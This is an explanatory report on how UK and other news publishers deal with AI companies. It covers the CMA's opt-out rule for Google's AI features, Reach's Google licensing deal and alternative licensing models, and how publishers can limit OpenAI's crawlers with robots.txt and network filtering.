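The American magazine publisher People Inc still faced this problem in August 2026. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, said he would like to block Google's AI uses but that doing so would also turn off search (Tobitt, 2026, *People Inc not blocking Google 'at the moment'*). Google supplied about 21% of the traffic to the company's main brands, down from around two-thirds at its peak, but Vogel thought that was still too much to lose.

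### What the CMA ordered

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to set binding rules for the company. It imposed the first of these, the publisher conduct requirement, on 3 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice*, Google must let publishers withhold the pages it collects for search from both training and grounding:

| Google's use of an article | Publisher's control before June 2026 | Control under the CMA's rule |
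|---|---|---|
| Training Gemini and grounding its answers | Google-Extended | Google-Extended, with any changes needed to make it effective |
| Fine-tuning the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode | None | Google-Extended |
| Grounding AI Overviews and AI Mode | Snippet limits, or leaving search | A separate control, by section of a site from 3 December 2026 and by page from 3 March 2027 |

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular job. The CMA added it after publishers warned that Google might otherwise fine-tune its models on articles they had withheld from grounding.

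The right to refuse has limits. A publisher has to opt out, although several publishers had asked the CMA to make Google seek their consent first. It cannot refuse AI Mode while accepting AI Overviews. Google doesn't have to remove articles that its models have already learned from, and may still obtain withheld articles from open-source datasets whose creators acquired them legally. The rule covers only answers shown to people in the UK, so it does not protect Reach's Irish titles when somebody in Dublin uses Google.

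Many publishers wanted the CMA to go further and make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA rejected the idea in its final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), although Tobitt's article on People Inc says it did require separate crawlers. The regulator thought they would work about as well as better controls but cost more. It also pointed out that somebody would still have to check how Google used the pages it collected.

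Google must not push a publisher down the ordinary search results for opting out. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* add that the publisher should not lose its snippets either. But the test is whether Google changed its rankings to penalise publishers that opt out, and the CMA accepts that Google may not be able to prevent every side effect. A publisher whose traffic fell after it opted out would struggle to tell a penalty from an ordinary change in the rankings. The CMA can demand Google's internal documents to find out.

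When Google uses an article in an AI answer, it must take reasonable steps to credit the article clearly and accurately and give readers a clear way to reach it. Publishers had asked for "prominent" credit or a minimum standard, but the CMA didn't want to dictate the design.

Google must also give each publisher figures on how often its work appears in AI answers, how often people click through, and which visits to its site came from those answers. The Mirror could then check whether people arriving from an AI Overview read a second article or leave at once. Google may combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so a publisher may not be able to tell which of the two is reducing its readership.

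If the CMA suspects a breach, it can demand information, commission an expert report or open an investigation. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives it these powers and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

### No duty to pay

The rule does not require Google to pay for anything. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation wanted the regulator to move faster on fair payment terms, arguing that AI Overviews are now so prominent that publishers wouldn't dare leave them. The CMA replied that the right to refuse would improve publishers' bargaining position. It promised to watch whether publishers get fair payment and, if needed, to work on further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value".

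In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks EU competition law. The investigation was still open in June 2026, when the CMA said it would take account of developments there. The Commission could find that Google broke the law, whereas the CMA stressed when announcing its rule that Google's status in the UK does not imply wrongdoing.

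### Google's switch

Google announced its new control on the day the CMA imposed the rule. It is a setting in Search Console, the free service that shows website owners how their pages perform in search, and it lets sites opt out of AI Mode and AI Overviews, including those in Discover. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, sites that opt out get no traffic from these features, but their ranking elsewhere in search isn't affected.

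Google first gave the control to a limited group of website owners and began acting on their choices on 17 June, Search Engine Roundtable reported. By the end of August, Google had extended it worldwide, which should have solved much of the problem Vogel had described a few weeks earlier. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Search Console Search Generative AI Control Page Adds Top-Level Notice* that in October Google added an explanation of when the setting for part of a site overrides the setting for the whole site. The Mirror could therefore treat its sports pages differently from its news pages.

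Google also introduced reports on how sites perform in its AI features. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) says the reports show impressions, meaning how often a site appears. The CMA's rule would require more from December, because a publisher can't tell from impressions alone how many readers it would lose by opting out.

There are no public figures yet on how many publishers have opted out or what happened to their traffic. Google must tell the CMA how many publishers use each control, and how many sites or pages are covered, in a report due on 3 January 2027. The CMA expects to require Google to publish a version of the report, but that version may not include every figure.

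At a Press Gazette event around the start of July, people in the industry were still urging publishers to try the control. Eugene Huang, a former Google employee who works for the AI company Prorata, said it would be a "travesty" if none did (Tobitt, 2026, *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*). He argued that the CMA would be watching how publishers reacted, and that experimenting would become harder as their traffic fell. His point about timing is sensible, though he had a commercial interest because Prorata sells publishers an alternative way to earn money from AI answers.

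Publishers have good reason to hesitate before opting out. In the invented example used earlier, the Mirror would earn £20 from 2,000 visits, but 800 of those people read an AI Overview and don't visit, which leaves it with £12. Suppose 100 of the remaining 1,200 visitors arrive through a link in the overview. If only the Mirror opts out, Google can write much the same overview from other newspapers' reports. The Mirror then loses those 100 visitors as well as the 800, and earns £11. It gets back to £20 only if everyone with the information opts out and the overview disappears.

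If every newspaper kept its train strike stories out of Google's AI answers, Google could still get the date from the rail union and the train companies, which want people to know it. But the Mirror may be the only place to read one of its exclusives for a few hours. The page-by-page control due in March should therefore be more useful to the Mirror than a site-wide switch, because the paper could withhold the exclusive and leave the strike story in.

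The protection for rankings applies only outside the AI features, so it may also become less useful as Google moves more of its results page into them. Southern (2026) reports in *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* that Google has begun to show Top Stories, its selection of news links, inside AI Overviews. A publisher that opts out would presumably lose its place there, even if its ranking elsewhere didn't change.

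### Selling the right to refuse

In July, Tobitt wrote that Google had reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. According to the article's subheading, publishers with the new deals can't opt out. No contract is public, so outsiders can't check either claim. But both are plausible, because Ponsford reported that the contracts cover AI Mode, and Google would be unlikely to pay to use articles there if the publisher could still withhold them.

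Under the CMA's notes, Google does not break the rule by negotiating an agreement with a publisher about that publisher's use of the controls. A publisher could still object that one stated purpose of the rule is to stop Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside search, and that a payment is an incentive. It could also argue that a take-it-or-leave-it offer isn't a negotiation, or that Google would be penalising the publisher for opting out if it ended the publisher's News Showcase payments for that reason. These arguments look weak, because the notes expressly permit deals and the CMA's examples of penalties all concern treatment in search results.

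The rule could have little practical effect, because each publisher that signs a deal makes refusal less useful for the rest. If the Express, the Guardian and a dozen others have licensed their strike coverage, a newspaper that refuses is in the £11 position, with no fee to make up for it. An adviser to major publishers told Ponsford that once a competitor had a deal, there was "no upside to saying no". Two respondents to the CMA, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, argued that Google's greater bargaining power had already undermined publishers' rights under the EU's 2019 copyright directive.

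The reply is that the right to refuse can raise a publisher's income even if the publisher sells it. Google may now have to pay for work it could previously take from any publisher that wanted to stay in search. On this view, a publisher that signs a deal has used the right by charging for access.

The CMA seems to take a similar view. It plans to monitor deals between Google and publishers as a possible sign that Google has more reason to pay. The CMA could therefore see a contract as evidence that the rule is working, even though Ponsford would see the same contract as evidence that the rule is becoming irrelevant. The fees are confidential, but they would help to settle the question, particularly if publishers that signed after June got more than similar publishers that signed before.

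The right to refuse probably raises the price, but only to the extent that Google believes a publisher would use it. The threat is weak from a newspaper that would fall from £12 to £11 by opting out, and stronger from one with many exclusives or from a large group of publishers acting together. Google signed the Guardian and the Financial Times before the rule existed, but the CMA had already designated Google by then, so it may have expected the rule. Those deals therefore don't show what the right was worth.

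### Reach's position

Neither Reach nor Google has said whether their contract stops Reach from opting out, or whether Reach used the control before it signed. If Reach accepted the terms reported for other UK publishers, it probably can't opt out until late 2028, unless it can end the contract early on 90 days' notice.

Reach would be giving up more than some of the other publishers that have signed. The Guardian and the Financial Times get most of their income from readers, as Ponsford notes, while Reach's websites depend heavily on advertising. But much of Reach's lost traffic came from Discover, and opting out of AI summaries wouldn't win back the places in that feed lost to YouTube videos.

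The CMA's rule is due to run until October 2030, so Reach should have almost two years after its current contract ends to use the right or sell it again.

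## Could the Google deal serve as a model for other AI companies?

Other AI companies could easily copy the main features of Reach's deal with Google: a payment, some joint experiments and a duration of about two years, though the announcement did not mention the duration. Several already pay publishers, sometimes on clearer terms. But other AI companies could not copy Google's control over search traffic or its existing payments to newspapers, which are probably major reasons British publishers have signed.

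North hasn't set out his argument in full, but a strong version would be roughly this. AI companies need accurate, current information, and Reach employs people who collect it, often in towns where few other newsrooms do. Google could already copy most of Reach's pages without a deal, but it agreed to pay. If the company best placed to take news for free will pay for it, its rivals have a poor excuse for offering nothing. A short contract limits what either side can lose if the price turns out to be wrong. The AI company also gets written permission, which is valuable because publishers keep suing AI companies.

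OpenAI could fairly argue that Google had reasons to pay Reach that other AI companies don't share. Google signed the deal four months after the CMA ruled that publishers could withhold their work from Google's AI answers, and it was already paying many publishers through News Showcase.

### What another company could copy

The payment is the easiest part of the deal to copy, but OpenAI was paying publishers long before Google's pilot began, so in paying them Google was following an existing model.

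The two-year term is more distinctive. News Corp's 2024 deal with OpenAI was worth $250m over five years, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The longer contract protects News Corp if AI companies lose interest in paying for news, but it also ties it to a 2024 price until about 2029. Reach can ask for more money in late 2028 but may be offered nothing. A short term makes sense while neither side knows how much news is worth to an AI product, and any AI company could offer one.

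Joint experiments are also easy to arrange. The Guardian's agreement with OpenAI, which predates Google's pilot, gives ChatGPT users extended summaries of the newspaper's articles with attribution and links, according to National Technology's *The Guardian strikes content partnership with OpenAI to expand journalism reach*. That arrangement sounds much like the "extended display rights" that Google later bought.

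Google's position in search gives some publishers a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever the fee. In August, Tobitt reported that Neil Vogel of People Inc still thought his company's exchange with Google worthwhile, even after years of falling search traffic. OpenAI and Amazon have no equivalent of Discover, and no annual Showcase payment that a publisher might fear losing. The CMA's rule covers only Google, so British publishers can't use it against other AI companies.

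Reach would lose little traffic by turning OpenAI down, so it can refuse a bad offer more freely than it could refuse Google's. But it should be wary of copying the Google deal in full. If the reported UK terms apply to Reach, Google gets training and grounding rights and a promise not to sue. Reach would be giving OpenAI the same rights without protecting any search traffic.

### How AI companies pay for news

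AI companies pay publishers in four main ways, although real contracts often mix them:

| Kind of deal | How the payment works | Example | Main risk for the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | A fixed sum covers broad use for several years | OpenAI and News Corp, 2024: $250m over five years | Use grows much faster than the fee |
| Usage-based | The AI company pays each time it uses an article | Amazon and Reach, 2026 | Income is unpredictable, and the publisher relies on the AI company's count |
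| Marketplace | Many publishers offer articles through one platform at a price per use | Microsoft and People Inc, 2025 | AI companies buy little |
| Bundled Google form | One payment covers display rights and experiments and, reportedly, training, grounding and a no-sue clause | Google and Reach, 2026 | Nobody can tell what each right is worth |

Vogel has tried two of these. In Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal*, he calls Microsoft's marketplace "a la carte" and his company's lump-sum deal with OpenAI "all you can eat". He was happy with either, as long as the AI company respected and paid for the content.

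Whether a flat fee or a payment per use is better for a publisher depends on how often people ask questions that need its articles. Suppose an AI company offers Reach a choice between £3m a year and a penny per use, the same as the invented figure for what the Mirror earns from a page view. Reach would earn more from the penny only if the company used its articles more than 300 million times a year, or about 820,000 times a day. That would be a lot for a voice assistant whose owners mostly ask for music and the weather, but it may not be for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. At a billion uses a year, the flat fee would work out at 0.3p per use.

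Meta's 2026 deal with News Corp is hard to place in the table because it is worth "up to" $50m a year, as Tobitt put it, which suggests that part of the money depends on something, perhaps usage. OpenAI's fee also averages $50m a year, so News Corp could receive up to $100m a year from the two companies. The Guardian and the Financial Times reportedly get single-figure millions of pounds from Google. This gap gives Reach little reason to use Google's price as the model for other deals, though it doesn't prove that Google pays badly, since News Corp is a much larger group with papers in three countries.

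Amazon's terms vary by publisher. It pays Reach based on use. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Amazon's agreement with The New York Times, announced in May 2025, lets it show summaries and short excerpts in products such as Alexa and train its models on the paper's content. A publisher with enough to offer can evidently negotiate its own terms, so an AI company may see little need for a standard model.

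### Training rights and who gets a deal

Rob Kelly, who hosts Media & the Machine and once ran a magazine company's licensing business, had recorded 99 AI licensing deals by September 2026. He told The Media Copilot that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. Training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50% of deals, while uses of content when an AI answers a question, such as grounding, are catching up.

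The two figures measure slightly different things because a contract can include training without emphasising it, so the share of deals that permit training may have fallen less than Kelly's numbers suggest. He doesn't think AI companies have run out of training material, but he sees the money moving towards using content to answer people's questions, which suits a news publisher like Reach.

It also suggests that Reach could make OpenAI a better offer than a copy of Google's reported terms, by selling grounding alone and leaving training rights for a separate negotiation. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) objects to that kind of split, arguing that grounding works only because developers first trained the model on publishers' work, so a price for grounding alone treats the training as free. That is a good reason to ask for both payments,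 but a publisher that can get only one may still be wise to take it, so long as the contract doesn't waive its claim to the other.

Madhav Chinnappa, who helped manage Google's partnerships with publishers for 13 years, told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, that OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. He said Google signed a few more, while Amazon and Microsoft were trying marketplaces. His description of Google looks dated, because its pilot now includes hundreds of publications.

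Britain is an exception to OpenAI's usual practice. The Financial Times became the first UK-based publisher to license its work to OpenAI in 2024, according to Digiday's *'The net is tightening' on AI scraping*, and the Guardian followed, though neither is the country's largest news publisher. OpenAI hasn't limited itself to one British partner, which helps Reach, but it already has licensed coverage of any big national event, so the Mirror's report of a train strike would add little. The Liverpool Echo's report of a Crown Court trial that no other outlet attended would add more. Reach's regional titles may therefore be a better basis for a deal than its national ones.

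Ponsford reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed no licensing deals with publishers by August 2026, and no news licence has come to light since. In October, Tobitt named Perplexity, Amazon and Meta as companies besides OpenAI with publisher deals, but she also left out Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic's absence from her list doesn't show that it had none. North's idea would be hardest to apply to a company that has never paid for news, because the company would have to accept the principle of paying before it could discuss the form of a deal.

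Kelly also says middle-sized publishers are squeezed. Big ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want people to discover them, but those in between have neither advantage. Reach is among Britain's biggest publishers by audience but has a small stock market value, so an American AI company might well consider it middle-sized.

A deal can include more than a fee. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI includes a button for requesting a quote, so someone who asks ChatGPT for a plumber can become a customer of a business on Yelp. Kelly expects news publishers to sell subscriptions and games in the same way. A chatbot answering a question about Manchester United could offer a subscription to the Manchester Evening News. Reach might value new subscribers more than another audio briefing.

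Traffic from ordinary links is a poor reason to sign an AI deal, so the fee, or something like Yelp's button, has to justify the contract. Publishers with deals used to get noticeably more clicks from AI products than those without, but Brookings reports that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025. Click-through rates from AI systems had fallen six-fold. Publishers without deals still did worse in absolute terms, though their numbers fell by a smaller proportion.

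### The prisoner's dilemma with two publishers

Many British publishers have accepted Google's terms despite how uncertain those terms are. One of Ponsford's sources, who advises major publishers, explained this as a prisoner's dilemma, saying "your competitors have already caved".

Imagine that Reach and one rival are the only news publishers in Britain, and that Google offers each a contract. The points below are invented and represent everything a publisher gets from its choice, including fees, readers and future bargaining power.

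| | Rival refuses | Rival signs |
|---|---|---|
| **Reach refuses** | Reach 4, rival 4 | Reach 0, rival 5 |
| **Reach signs** | Reach 5, rival 0 | Reach 2, rival 2 |

If both publishers refuse, Google has no licensed British news and must make a better offer, worth 4 to each. If only one signs, it gets the fee and whatever clicks the AI answers still produce, while Google no longer needs the other. If both sign, each gets a modest fee and has little bargaining power left.

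Reach doesn't know what its rival will do, so it considers both cases. If the rival refuses, Reach gets 5 by signing and 4 by refusing. If the rival signs, Reach gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing. Signing is better either way, and because the table is symmetrical, the rival reaches the same conclusion. They both sign and get 2 each, although they would each have got 4 if both had refused. Agreeing to refuse wouldn't help unless something made them keep the promise, since each would still gain a point by breaking it.

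### Would refusing together win better terms?

The argument depends heavily on the payoff of 4, which the publishers get only if Google responds to a joint refusal by paying more. Google might instead decide to do without British newspapers. If failure would leave both publishers with nothing, refusing together is worth 4 multiplied by the chance of success, which beats the 2 they get from signing only if that chance is better than even. If the chance is worse than even, there is no dilemma, and signing gets the publishers the best result available.

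Denmark offers the closest thing to a test. Almost the whole Danish news industry, including the public broadcaster, negotiates collectively through the DPCMO, which it set up in 2021. The Reuters Institute reports that the group has interim agreements with Google and other search engines for the snippets they display, but is still arguing with Google over the final price. Neither the group nor any individual Danish publisher has a deal with OpenAI. The group's chief executive, Karen Rønde, said the AI companies did not dispute having trained on Danish journalism but would not pay for it. In February 2026 the group announced that it was suing OpenAI.

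Danish publishers have stayed united, but the largest AI companies still haven't paid them. This is evidence against putting the value of joint refusal as high as 4. However, Denmark has only about six million people, so an AI company can neglect Danish news without losing much. British publishers would be refusing in a much bigger market, but they write in English, so Google could fill some of the gap from American and Irish newspapers.

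A real market also has many more than two publishers, which makes joint refusal harder to organize, and Google doesn't need all of them. If forty publishers refused and two signed, the forty would have given up their fees for very little gain. Joint refusal is more likely to work when the reporting can't be replaced, such as local court cases and exclusives. Publishers that agreed among themselves to boycott a buyer might also have to answer to competition regulators. Brookings points to Australia and Canada, where legislators have created frameworks for news publishers to bargain with platforms.

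The payoff of zero for a lone refuser is also questionable, because that publisher keeps its right to sue and can sign later if the price improves. If those options are worth 3, signing is no longer always the best choice. When its rival signs, Reach gets 3 by refusing and only 2 by signing. Reach would then want to do the opposite of its rival. The New York Times, which has sued OpenAI while licensing its work to Amazon, may be in a similar position. Reach has far less money for lawyers, so its payoff from refusing alone is probably closer to zero.

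Publishers will also negotiate with Google again when their two-year contracts end. Suppose each publisher refuses to sign until the other does, then signs in every later round. If Reach signs first, it gets 5 points instead of 4 in that round, but 2 instead of 4 in every later round. If it values each round at half the one before, the later losses total 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, or 2 points. That is more than the 1-point gain, so Reach does better by refusing. The two choices would be equal if it valued each round at a third of the one before.

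Reach has reasons to value money now much more than money later, including its pension payments in 2027. There may also be no later round, since the adviser who spoke to Ponsford thought Google would no longer need to pay once it had won the consumer AI market. If publishers believe 2026 is their only chance to be paid, they lose nothing later by signing now, and the simple version of the dilemma applies again.

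The 90-day exit that one publisher described makes signing less of a commitment. A publisher could take Google's money now and give notice if a serious joint effort began, so the deals needn't rule out collective action for two years. But leaving has the same problem as refusing. If every other publisher gave notice, the one that stayed would be in the 5 position. The exit is more useful for escaping a contract that has turned out badly than for organising a boycott.

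### Critics and signatories

Jason Kint, of the trade body Digital Content Next, told Ponsford that Google was bundling rights into larger deals to avoid putting a direct price on content, because paying everybody for a licence would cut its margins. This is a serious objection to using the deal as a model, since a bundle with a secret price does little to make the next negotiation easier. Suppose Google pays a publisher £3m, and privately values the grounding at £1m and the promise not to sue at £2m. A rival company that wants only grounding can't learn the price of grounding from the total, even if the total leaks.

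Buttle proposed an alternative in December 2025. Google would pay publishers each time it summarised their work in AI Overviews, AI Mode or Gemini, and publishers would set their own prices and decide when to license. He thought Google preferred to sign the largest publishers first, so that their terms became the norm for everyone else. Brookings makes a related point about timing: prices and habits that settle now will be hard to change, and publishers that treat today's terms as final may give up larger claims that the courts haven't yet decided. (Google and Microsoft both donate to Brookings, which makes its criticism of them a little more striking.)

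Chinnappa criticises the contracts more than the publishers. He accepts that a deal might be viable for somebody "optimising for the short term", but thinks such deals are bad for a varied and sustainable news industry in the long run. He also thinks publishers have not understood that the old exchange of articles for traffic is over.

The publishers who sign also have a reasonable case. One, which was already losing readers to AI Overviews, told Ponsford that it was weighing that loss against the revenue it would gain, and that it planned to accept. Jon Slade of the Financial Times went further when he announced his company's deal in February. According to Tobitt, he hoped such agreements would "reset the dynamics" of a system that had rewarded clickbait and copies, and send money to organisations that check their stories before publication. He also argued that AI products would be more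 reliable if the people who produced the journalism were paid fairly.

Slade's hope depends on the payments rewarding good reporting, and a flat fee doesn't obviously do that. The Mirror would earn the same from Google whether it broke a story or rewrote somebody else's. A usage-based deal comes closer, though it could also reward whichever newspaper publishes the most searchable summary. The pragmatic publisher has the better argument for signing, that the harm is happening anyway and some money is better than none. That justifies accepting Google's offer, but it is a poor reason to treat the offer as a model.

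On the public evidence, Reach's deal with Amazon is a better model than its deal with Google. The Amazon deal ties payment to something both sides can define, and another AI company could adopt it without owning a search engine. Its weakness is that someone has to keep count of whatever the payment is based on.

### SPUR and collective licensing

The publishers' coalition SPUR (Standards for Publisher Usage Rights), which is funded entirely by its members, is trying to solve that problem. It wants to create shared technical standards and a licensing framework that publishers can use in their own negotiations. It does not negotiate a price for them. Members remain free to sign any deal they like, and the Guardian and the Financial Times, which helped to found SPUR, have both signed with Google.

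At the start of October 2026, SPUR published its Content Telemetry Standard. SPUR is asking AI companies to record when their systems retrieve a publisher's content, cite it, or use it as evidence or reference (Granger, 2026, *SPUR Coalition unveils new Content Telemetry Standard*). Suppose an AI company's crawler fetches the Mirror's strike story once and the company then uses its copy to answer 10,000 questions. The Mirror's own records would show only one visit. Under the standard, the company would report the other uses too, and the Mirror could charge for them.

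The standard works only if AI companies adopt it. SPUR has invited major technology firms to join an advisory board, but they have a reason to hesitate, since better records would help publishers ask for more money. They can also get articles without dealing with publishers. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *SPUR releases AI content tracking standard, invites tech firms to advisory board*, relays the complaint that free credits from scraping and grounding services provide articles much faster than a licence negotiation does.

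On 12 October, the day before Reach announced its Google deal, the SPUR coalition added more than 40 members, taking it past 80 in over 20 countries. They included The New York Times, The Economist and Agence France-Presse, as reported in The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026). Granger (2026), in *AI doesn't adhere to borders*, mentions smaller additions, including the local site Blog Preston, Japan's newspaper association and a network that represents 120 independent community publishers. Having hyperlocal sites as members lets the coalition represent reporting that AI companies would struggle to replace.

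It is unclear whether Reach is a member. In March, North was still weighing the cost of membership against its benefits. Reach is not a founder, and it isn't among the prominent new members that Tobitt and The Straits Times listed in October. A company with 120 brands would have been a notable recruit, so Reach probably hadn't joined by then. The standard could still help Reach if it isn't a member. For example, if Amazon adopted the standard, Reach would have a better way to check how often Alexa used its articles.

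Other groups want to sell licences jointly. Really Simple Licensing (RSL) began as a way for websites to publish terms that crawlers can read, such as a price for AI training. Its RSL Collective, launched in September 2025, plans to sell AI companies one licence covering every member's content. When the Reuters Institute described the collective, it had about 1,500 members, including the Guardian, People Inc and Reddit, but the licence was not yet active. Publishers would be able to withhold particular content or stay out of a licence with a given AI company.

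Chinnappa proposes a more restrictive system. He told Ponsford that publishers should block crawlers together and sell access through a shared API for a subscription fee. He sees good potential in the SPUR coalition but doubts that AI companies will agree to share usage data, as it wants. With an API, publishers would own the delivery system and could keep their own records. Those records would show each request for the strike story, but not how many answers an AI company generated from its stored copy, so publishers would need either a contract that limited storage or some of the reporting that SPUR proposes. They would also have to keep out scrapers, which North says is hard.

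Chinnappa says an individual deal and a collective access deal "are not mutually exclusive". That is right as long as the individual contract lets the publisher license the same work elsewhere. Google would have little reason to buy Reach's articles from a collective before 2028 if it already has them under its own contract. But Reach could still sell them through a collective to OpenAI or Anthropic. A small AI company that would never negotiate with Reach directly might also pay for a collective licence that covered hundreds of publishers.

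## How does OpenAI use news pages, and can a publisher stop it?

A publisher can tell OpenAI's training and search crawlers to stay off its site, and OpenAI says they will obey. OpenAI makes no such promise about the pages ChatGPT opens to answer a user's question, though a publisher can try to block those visits. A publisher can do very little about copies that OpenAI gets from others or collected years ago.

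### Four routes into ChatGPT

Most websites have a public text file, robots.txt, in which the owner states which parts of the site bots may fetch. The owner can set different rules for different bots by name. OpenAI publishes its bots' names in its documentation for website owners.

Suppose again that the Mirror has just published its train strike story. OpenAI's GPTBot may collect the page for training, and its OAI-SearchBot may collect it so that ChatGPT can find it when searching the web. The Mirror can refuse GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot, which keeps it in ChatGPT's search answers. If it allows both, OpenAI may fetch the page once and use the copy for both purposes.

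A third bot, ChatGPT-User, can fetch pages when a user asks a question, which is a form of grounding. If the user wants to know whether trains are running on Friday, it may open the strike story. OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to these visits because a user triggers them. Its documentation used to list ChatGPT-User among the bots that followed robots.txt, but OpenAI removed that wording on 9 December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

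The story can also reach OpenAI through other people's copies. Common Crawl, a non-profit, uses a bot named CCBot to copy a large part of the web and gives the results away. OpenAI used Common Crawl data to train GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Commercial scrapers sell what they collect. Another news site may carry the Mirror's story under licence and allow GPTBot to crawl its pages. In a 2024 position paper, OpenAI described robots.txt as "an incomplete solution", partly because creators often don't control the websites where their work appears.

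| Route | Bot | Does it obey robots.txt? | What a publisher loses by blocking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | GPTBot | Yes, OpenAI says | Nothing in ChatGPT search |
| Search | OAI-SearchBot | Yes, OpenAI says | Its place in search answers, though a plain link may remain |
| A user's question | ChatGPT-User | Perhaps not | ChatGPT can't open the page for the user |
| Other people's copies | CCBot and many others | Depends on the operator | Varies; CCBot also supplies academic researchers |

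OpenAI has one more bot, OAI-AdsBot, but it visits only pages that advertisers submit, so it is unlikely to open the strike story.

### What a server log can prove

The Mirror's server logs every request, normally with the time, the page, the numerical internet address the request came from and the name the bot gave. Anyone can write a scraper that uses the name GPTBot, so the name is weak evidence of who sent the request. But OpenAI publishes the addresses its bots use, and a publisher can check the log against them. Newswire's *What AI bots did on a New Zealand news site* (2026) describes software that does this automatically and labels each visit verified, spoofed or unverified.

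A verified log line is good evidence that OpenAI fetched the strike story at, say, 9.04 on Monday, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI then did with it. OpenAI says only that it "may" train on what GPTBot collects. It could also train on a page that OAI-SearchBot fetched, if the Mirror's rules allowed both bots. The log also can't show how many ChatGPT answers were later based on a stored copy, a gap that SPUR's telemetry standard is meant to fill.

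Older training is even harder to trace. OpenAI introduced GPTBot in August 2023, months after ChatGPT became famous, so a log from 2021 can't contain the name. At best it would contain a visit from CCBot, which would show that Common Crawl had the page but not that OpenAI trained on it. A publisher can also try to get a model to repeat its articles word for word, but a model that repeats the Mirror's sentences may have learned them from a site that republished them.

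Reach can therefore document recent visits more easily than past training. If its letter to OpenAI is about pages that ChatGPT opens today, Reach could get dates and addresses from its own logs. To show that its articles were used to train a model years ago, it would probably need OpenAI's records.

### Asking bots to leave, and making them

In April 2026 the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees internet standards, published a workshop report on AI and website owners' preferences. The report distinguishes declarations, such as robots.txt and terms of service, from active measures, such as paywalls and selective blocking. North's "do not step on the grass" signs are declarations.

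To refuse training while staying in ChatGPT's search answers, the Mirror needs only four lines:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The slash stands for the whole site, but the Mirror could name a single section instead. OpenAI says a change can take about 24 hours to affect its search results, so the file is a poor way to protect an exclusive that rivals will match within hours, unless the rule is already in place.

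Refusing training is easy, so it is surprising how many sites haven't done it. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, found that 41.3% of the sites it crawled blocked CCBot entirely and about 38% blocked GPTBot. Some of the others may have licences, and some may never have looked at their robots.txt file.

Website owners have had to keep separate rules for each AI company's crawlers. On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would recognise a shared instruction refusing AI training. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) also lists Anthropic as a backer, and Kevin Kelley, an Anthropic employee, drafted the instruction. Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* keeps the existing robots.txt syntax and adds a name that identifies a purpose, AI training, rather than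 a particular bot.

*Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that none of the three companies honoured the opt-out signal at the start of November, and that a site's existing rules, even one addressed to all bots, don't count as using it. OpenAI promised to adopt the signal "in the coming months", so Search Engine World, a site for search specialists, advised site owners to keep their GPTBot rule for now.

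At OpenAI, the new signal will cover only training. Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, has devised robots.txt wording that lets an owner separately allow or refuse search, AI training and "ai-input", which roughly means grounding. This wording also only states a preference, but it would suit a newspaper better, since a paper might want to appear in search results without having ChatGPT summarise its stories.

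Network filtering can block ChatGPT-User whatever robots.txt contains, because it doesn't rely on the bot to comply. Software in front of the site checks each request and refuses those the site's owner doesn't want, based on the internet address, the name given, or behaviour such as opening hundreds of pages a minute. OpenAI confirms that filtering can block its crawlers in its advice to advertisers, which suggests checking services such as Cloudflare and Akamai if the crawlers can't reach a page.

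Filtering costs money and makes mistakes. A filter strict enough to stop scrapers that imitate an ordinary browser can also block real readers and search engine crawlers. News UK, which publishes The Times and The Sun, started with a block list, which refuses named bots and admits everything else. A scraper could get past that by using an unlisted name. The company has since moved to an allow list, which admits only the bots it has chosen. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Fifth of News UK website traffic was 'non-human' in past six months* that the company's chief technology officer, Tom Jackson, still called this "not really nuanced and sophisticated enough".

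Chris Dicker, whose company Candr Media owns the product-testing site Trusted Reviews, uses Cloudflare and Tollbit to control and catalogue bots. He told Ponsford (2026), in *Publishers versus bots*, that they keep coming anyway. His site now carries a notice making access subject to a "contractual payment obligation", and he could invoice companies that ignore it £500 per article. He chose contract law because it avoids the argument over whether the copying infringes copyright.

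Anyone can read a Reach site's robots.txt file by adding "/robots.txt" to the site's web address. The Mirror and the Liverpool Echo have separate files, and either can change at any time, so in a dispute with OpenAI the rules that matter are those in place on the day a bot visited. If a Reach site allowed GPTBot at the time, OpenAI could reply that the site had permitted the visit.

### 1.6 million visits and 300 clicks

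Ponsford reported that Trusted Reviews counted 1.6 million visits from OpenAI's bots in a single day, against about 300 clicks from ChatGPT. That is more than 18 bot visits a second, and roughly 5,300 for each click.

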